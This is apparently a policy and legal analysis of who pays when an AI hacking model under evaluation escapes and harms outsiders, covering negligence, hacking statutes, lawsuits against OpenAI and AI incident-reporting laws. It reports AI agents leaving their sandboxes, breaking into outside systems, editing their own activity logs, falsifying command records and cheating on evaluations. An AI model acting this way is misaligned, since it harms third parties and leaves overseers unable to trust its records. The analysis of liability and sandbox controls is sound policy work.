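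The type of loss may be the clinic's biggest problem. Courts are reluctant to compensate financial loss in negligence if the claimant suffered no injury or damage to property. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on the work it couldn't do during the power cut. In 2019, California's Supreme Court similarly refused to compensate businesses that had lost income because of a gas leak near Los Angeles. Income lost from cancelled appointments looks very much like this kind of loss. The clinic would have a better claim if the model had deleted its records, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

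### Work done by a contractor

If the vendor left the route open, the clinic might still prefer to sue the lab, which probably has more money. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, but a client is usually not liable for the negligence of an independent contractor. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in 2020 in a case about a self-employed doctor who had examined job applicants for Barclays Bank. A contractor runs its own business, so it can control its work and insure against its mistakes.

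The rule does not excuse a lab's own carelessness. The clinic could still argue that the lab chose a poor vendor, ran the model without filters in an environment it had not checked, or told the model that every machine it could reach was part of the exercise.

The law also makes an exception for dangerous work. In *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin Brothers* (1934), a company hired photographers to take pictures inside a cinema. The photographers lit the room with burning magnesium powder and set fire to a curtain, and the court held the company liable to the cinema's owner. English judges have since narrowed the exception to work that is exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take. The exception would probably not help the clinic, because a properly sealed sandbox makes a hacking test fairly safe.

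Many American courts ask instead whether the work carried a special danger unless someone took particular precautions. Running an unfiltered hacking model fits that description quite well. But the courts developed this exception for physical harm, so it may again not cover the clinic's loss.

### Who pays when several parties are liable

If the clinic wins against both the lab and the vendor, the amount each owes depends on whether their liability is joint or proportionate. Under joint liability, each owes the clinic the full amount until the clinic has been fully paid, and whichever pays can recover a contribution from the other. Under proportionate liability, each owes only its own share.

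The difference between proportionate and joint liability matters most when one party cannot pay. In the three-firm version of the case, the vendor's Shapley share was $19,500. If the vendor went bankrupt, the clinic would recover $79,500 under proportionate liability, but the full $99,000 under joint liability.

English courts generally apply joint liability when several parties cause a single, indivisible harm. They then split the cost between the defendants as they consider just, given how responsible each was. California applies joint liability to economic losses, such as lost income, and proportionate liability to losses such as distress. Joint liability can be harsh on a party with a small share of the fault, but it still seems fairer to an outsider like the clinic, which cannot see how the lab and vendor divided the work and had no chance to check whether either could pay.

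The clinic also needs evidence. The American law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the party that caused the incident held the main records and examined them only when prompted by an outside event. A lawsuit would let the clinic demand those records, but only if it knew whom to sue and the records still existed. The records must also be reliable. In AISI's test, the agent edited its own public activity, so Lowenstein Sandler recommends considering independent logs that agents cannot alter.

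### Hacking laws without a human hacker

Hacking statutes look more promising for victims than negligence claims because they cover the financial losses that negligence law often excludes. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue for certain losses, typically if those losses total at least $5,000 within a year. California's computer crime law also lets victims sue.

However, these laws depend on what the defendant intended or knew. The main American offences require intentional access without authorisation, and California's requires that the defendant acted knowingly. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the defendant must have intended to gain access and known that it was unauthorised. The lab and the vendor did not want the model to enter the clinic's system and did not know that it would. The US Act also rules out claims for negligently designed software, so a claimant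 cannot use it to sue for negligent design instead of proving intent.

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), is testing how far California's law reaches. On September 29, it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one strongly suspects. The allegation is more plausible against OpenAI than it would be against Irregular or its customers, because OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7, two days after taking offline a server that its agents had compromised. But OpenAI could have known that its agents might get out without knowing that they would enter Hugging Face.

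LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January, under which a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Losing that defense does not prove that OpenAI knew anything. According to the complaint, some agents' reasoning also described their conduct as out of scope. If a court attributed an agent's knowledge to OpenAI, as courts often do with an employee's, the hacking law would fit much better. Lowenstein Sandler cautions that what an agent understood does not by itself settle legal intent.

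Krook proposes changing the law to make users liable without proof of fault where the risks are common knowledge, and to create similar offences for developers whose systems cause public harm. He would also make it an offence to knowingly bypass a model's guardrails. That offence would need an exception for authorised tests, since evaluators switch off filters for good reasons.

### Suing a government institute

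If AISI had run the test, the clinic would sue AISI's parent government department. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the British state liable for its employees' wrongs much as a private employer would be. English courts seldom hold a public body liable for failing to protect someone from a danger it did not create, but AISI would find it hard to use this defence because its own test created the danger.

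The closest precedent is *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). Officers who were supposed to be supervising young offenders on an island went to bed, and the boys escaped in one yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe a duty of care to the owners of nearby boats. Like the officers, AISI had control over something it knew might misbehave. The case against AISI is stronger because a model, unlike the boys, cannot be held responsible for its own conduct.

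An American clinic would have trouble suing AISI in American courts, where foreign states are generally immune. An exception covers some wrongs committed in the United States, but a federal appeals court read it narrowly in 2017. An American had accused Ethiopia of infecting his computer in Maryland with spyware, and the court held that Ethiopia was immune because the wrong had not taken place entirely in the United States. A model run from Britain would probably raise the same problem, so the clinic would do better to sue in England.

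In the actual incident, the maintainer who refused the malicious code may have lost only time and peace of mind, which would hardly support a negligence claim. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that breach of a platform's terms may be the most immediate basis for a legal claim, since GitHub confirmed that the agent had violated its terms. That claim would belong to GitHub rather than the maintainer.

### The suits and inquiries so far

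LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access, including through its agents. It is not asking for damages. Because Hugging Face was the victim, LASST has to show an injury of its own, and it says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing officials and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST's founder told WIRED that it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, was taking no action. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

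California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance (interference with rights the public shares). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts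 and heavily limited records.

The state is seeking court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently, but the court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits seem likely to matter more than the penalties.

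OpenAI's spokesperson said California's lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs' models also broke into companies, but OpenAI ran its own test and had more warning than the labs that used Irregular.

The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over broader risks to consumers. Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June, asked a court to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight. Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement.

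Hugging Face would not receive damages from either the LASST suit or the Californian one. Both suits also concern a test that OpenAI controlled almost entirely, so they are unlikely to show how a court would divide liability between a lab and a vendor.

### How AI statutes treat testing

The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market. This exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that it meets the Act's requirements. A hacking test that reaches the internet by accident does not obviously fit that definition. Even AISI's test, which was deliberately connected to the internet, was meant to measure dangerous abilities, not compliance.

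The exclusion also ends when a model is released, so it would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. It would probably cover OpenAI's unreleased research model, which was involved in the same attack. Developers of the most capable released models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025 gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving such a model.

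The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its tools and services, setting out the information and technical help they will give. The preamble mentions model testing and evaluation among these services. But the rule covers only systems for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment or medical devices, so it would not normally apply to a lab testing a general-purpose model. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

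The EU's new Product Liability Directive would not help the clinic either. It covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove negligence. However, only individuals can claim, and the Directive excludes damage to property used exclusively for work and to data used for professional purposes. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that it never put the product on the market. A pet owner might have a claim if a released model destroyed their private files.

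California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. As enacted, the law recognises four kinds:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
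- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. There is a stronger case that the fourth category applies, since some agents falsified records of their own commands. That category excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. A regulator would still have to show the higher catastrophic risk that the category requires. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the attack and that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin,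 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on advanced AI that include incident reporting (AEI, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*).

The proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act has the broadest exclusion for testing. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government orders it. They would also have to report certain events, including loss of control, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill would therefore probably not have required a report on the attack its sponsors cited. This may be because the draft was dated July 13, before the attack was public. The bill will lapse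 if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January.

### Should testing be excluded?

Testers try to provoke bad behaviour, so a duty to report all of it would send regulators too many reports to handle. AISI found that five leading models tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations at rates of 8 to 14%. At the lower rate, the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review would have produced over 11,000 reports. Developers might also test less if every worrying result had legal consequences. Some tests also need realistic conditions. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argues that evaluators must get as close as possible to the threat they are measuring (*AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks*, Claims Journal, 2026, republished from Bloomberg).

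These are good reasons to exclude what happens inside a test, but they don't apply once a model reaches someone outside it. The clinic's loss is the same whether the model was on sale or under evaluation, and the missing filters make a test more dangerous than ordinary use. Reports of actual break-ins would also be few, since Anthropic found only four incidents in about 481 million transcripts. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne told Bloomberg that there may be victims nobody knows about, and a reporting duty that excludes testing wouldn't help find them. Lawmakers could keep most of the benefit of an exclusion by ending it whenever a model accesses a system, or deceives a person, outside the test.

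Excluding tests from an AI statute also does not exempt the tester from other laws. The AI Act requires excluded testing to comply with other EU law, and a negligence claim does not depend on whether anyone had to file a report.

### Anthropic's rules for its partners

On August 31, while lawmakers debated, Anthropic announced that it had asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The practices apply when partners run cyber evaluations with their own tools or sandboxes, and Anthropic says it follows them internally too.

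By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and the partner must verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner first decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. The partner should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. Every prompt must state the permitted targets and actions. Limits must be written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because a description may be false. A monitor that has been given the scope must watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes out of scope.

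These rules address most of the failures in the Irregular cases. But Anthropic does not say what happens to a partner that breaks them, or who must warn and compensate outsiders. The clinic is not a party to the rules, so it normally could not enforce them, but it could use them as evidence. A vendor that skipped a check its customer had asked for would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care. The clinic could also use a lab's public promises, such as OpenAI's goal of alerting its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes, as evidence against that lab.

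A contract can include an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's losses. If the vendor had given one, the lab could pay the clinic and then recover the money from the vendor, up to any limit in the contract. An indemnity is worth little, however, if the vendor is small and uninsured. Anthropic's rules contain nothing about indemnities or insurance, so they do not show who would finally pay. Insurance for such losses may be getting harder to find, since Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to review their assumptions about insurance and asks whether their contracts require notice when an incident spreads from a vendor's environment to theirs.

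### The clinical-trial rule

Drug companies have outsourced risky tests for decades. The sponsor of a clinical trial, the organisation that starts and manages it, often pays a contract research organisation to run much of it. Under international guidelines on good clinical practice, the sponsor can delegate tasks but remains ultimately responsible for participants' safety and the reliability of the data.

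American regulations let a sponsor transfer obligations to a contractor only in writing, and any obligation not listed in the document stays with the sponsor. The contractor answers to the regulator for the obligations it takes on. Under such a rule, a contract that provided for "review of logs" without naming a reviewer would have left that review with the lab.

The comparison depends on who counts as the sponsor.

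| Role in a clinical trial | Irregular's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The lab that commissioned the test | AISI |
| Contract research organisation | Irregular | None |
| Maker of the product | The same lab | Anthropic or OpenAI |
| People at risk | Outsiders who never agreed | Outsiders who never agreed |

The rule would suit a commissioned test well, because the lab chooses the vendor, benefits from the result and can refuse to start. Reed and colleagues object to placing the whole burden on one party in an AI supply chain, because that party would be liable for matters beyond its knowledge and control. But the lab, as sponsor, can demand information and inspection rights before it hires anyone, and keeping it responsible does not release the vendor from responsibility.

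EU countries must ensure that people injured in clinical trials can get compensation, through insurance or a similar arrangement. A comparable rule could require a lab to insure against harm to outsiders before running an unfiltered model. The case for protecting the clinic is stronger because, unlike trial participants, it never gave its consent.

The main obstacle is enforcement. Drug regulators can stop a trial or reject its data, but no comparable authority approves hacking tests. A lab could promise in its contracts to keep ultimate responsibility, but the promise would help the clinic only if the contract let outsiders enforce it or a legislature made it law.

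When an institute runs its own test, the rule would make the institute responsible, not the developer. The developer would still be expected to tell the institute what it knows about the risks, as a drug maker is when it supplies its product for someone else's trial. Anthropic would have had to warn AISI about Mythos 5 as soon as it found the earlier break-in.
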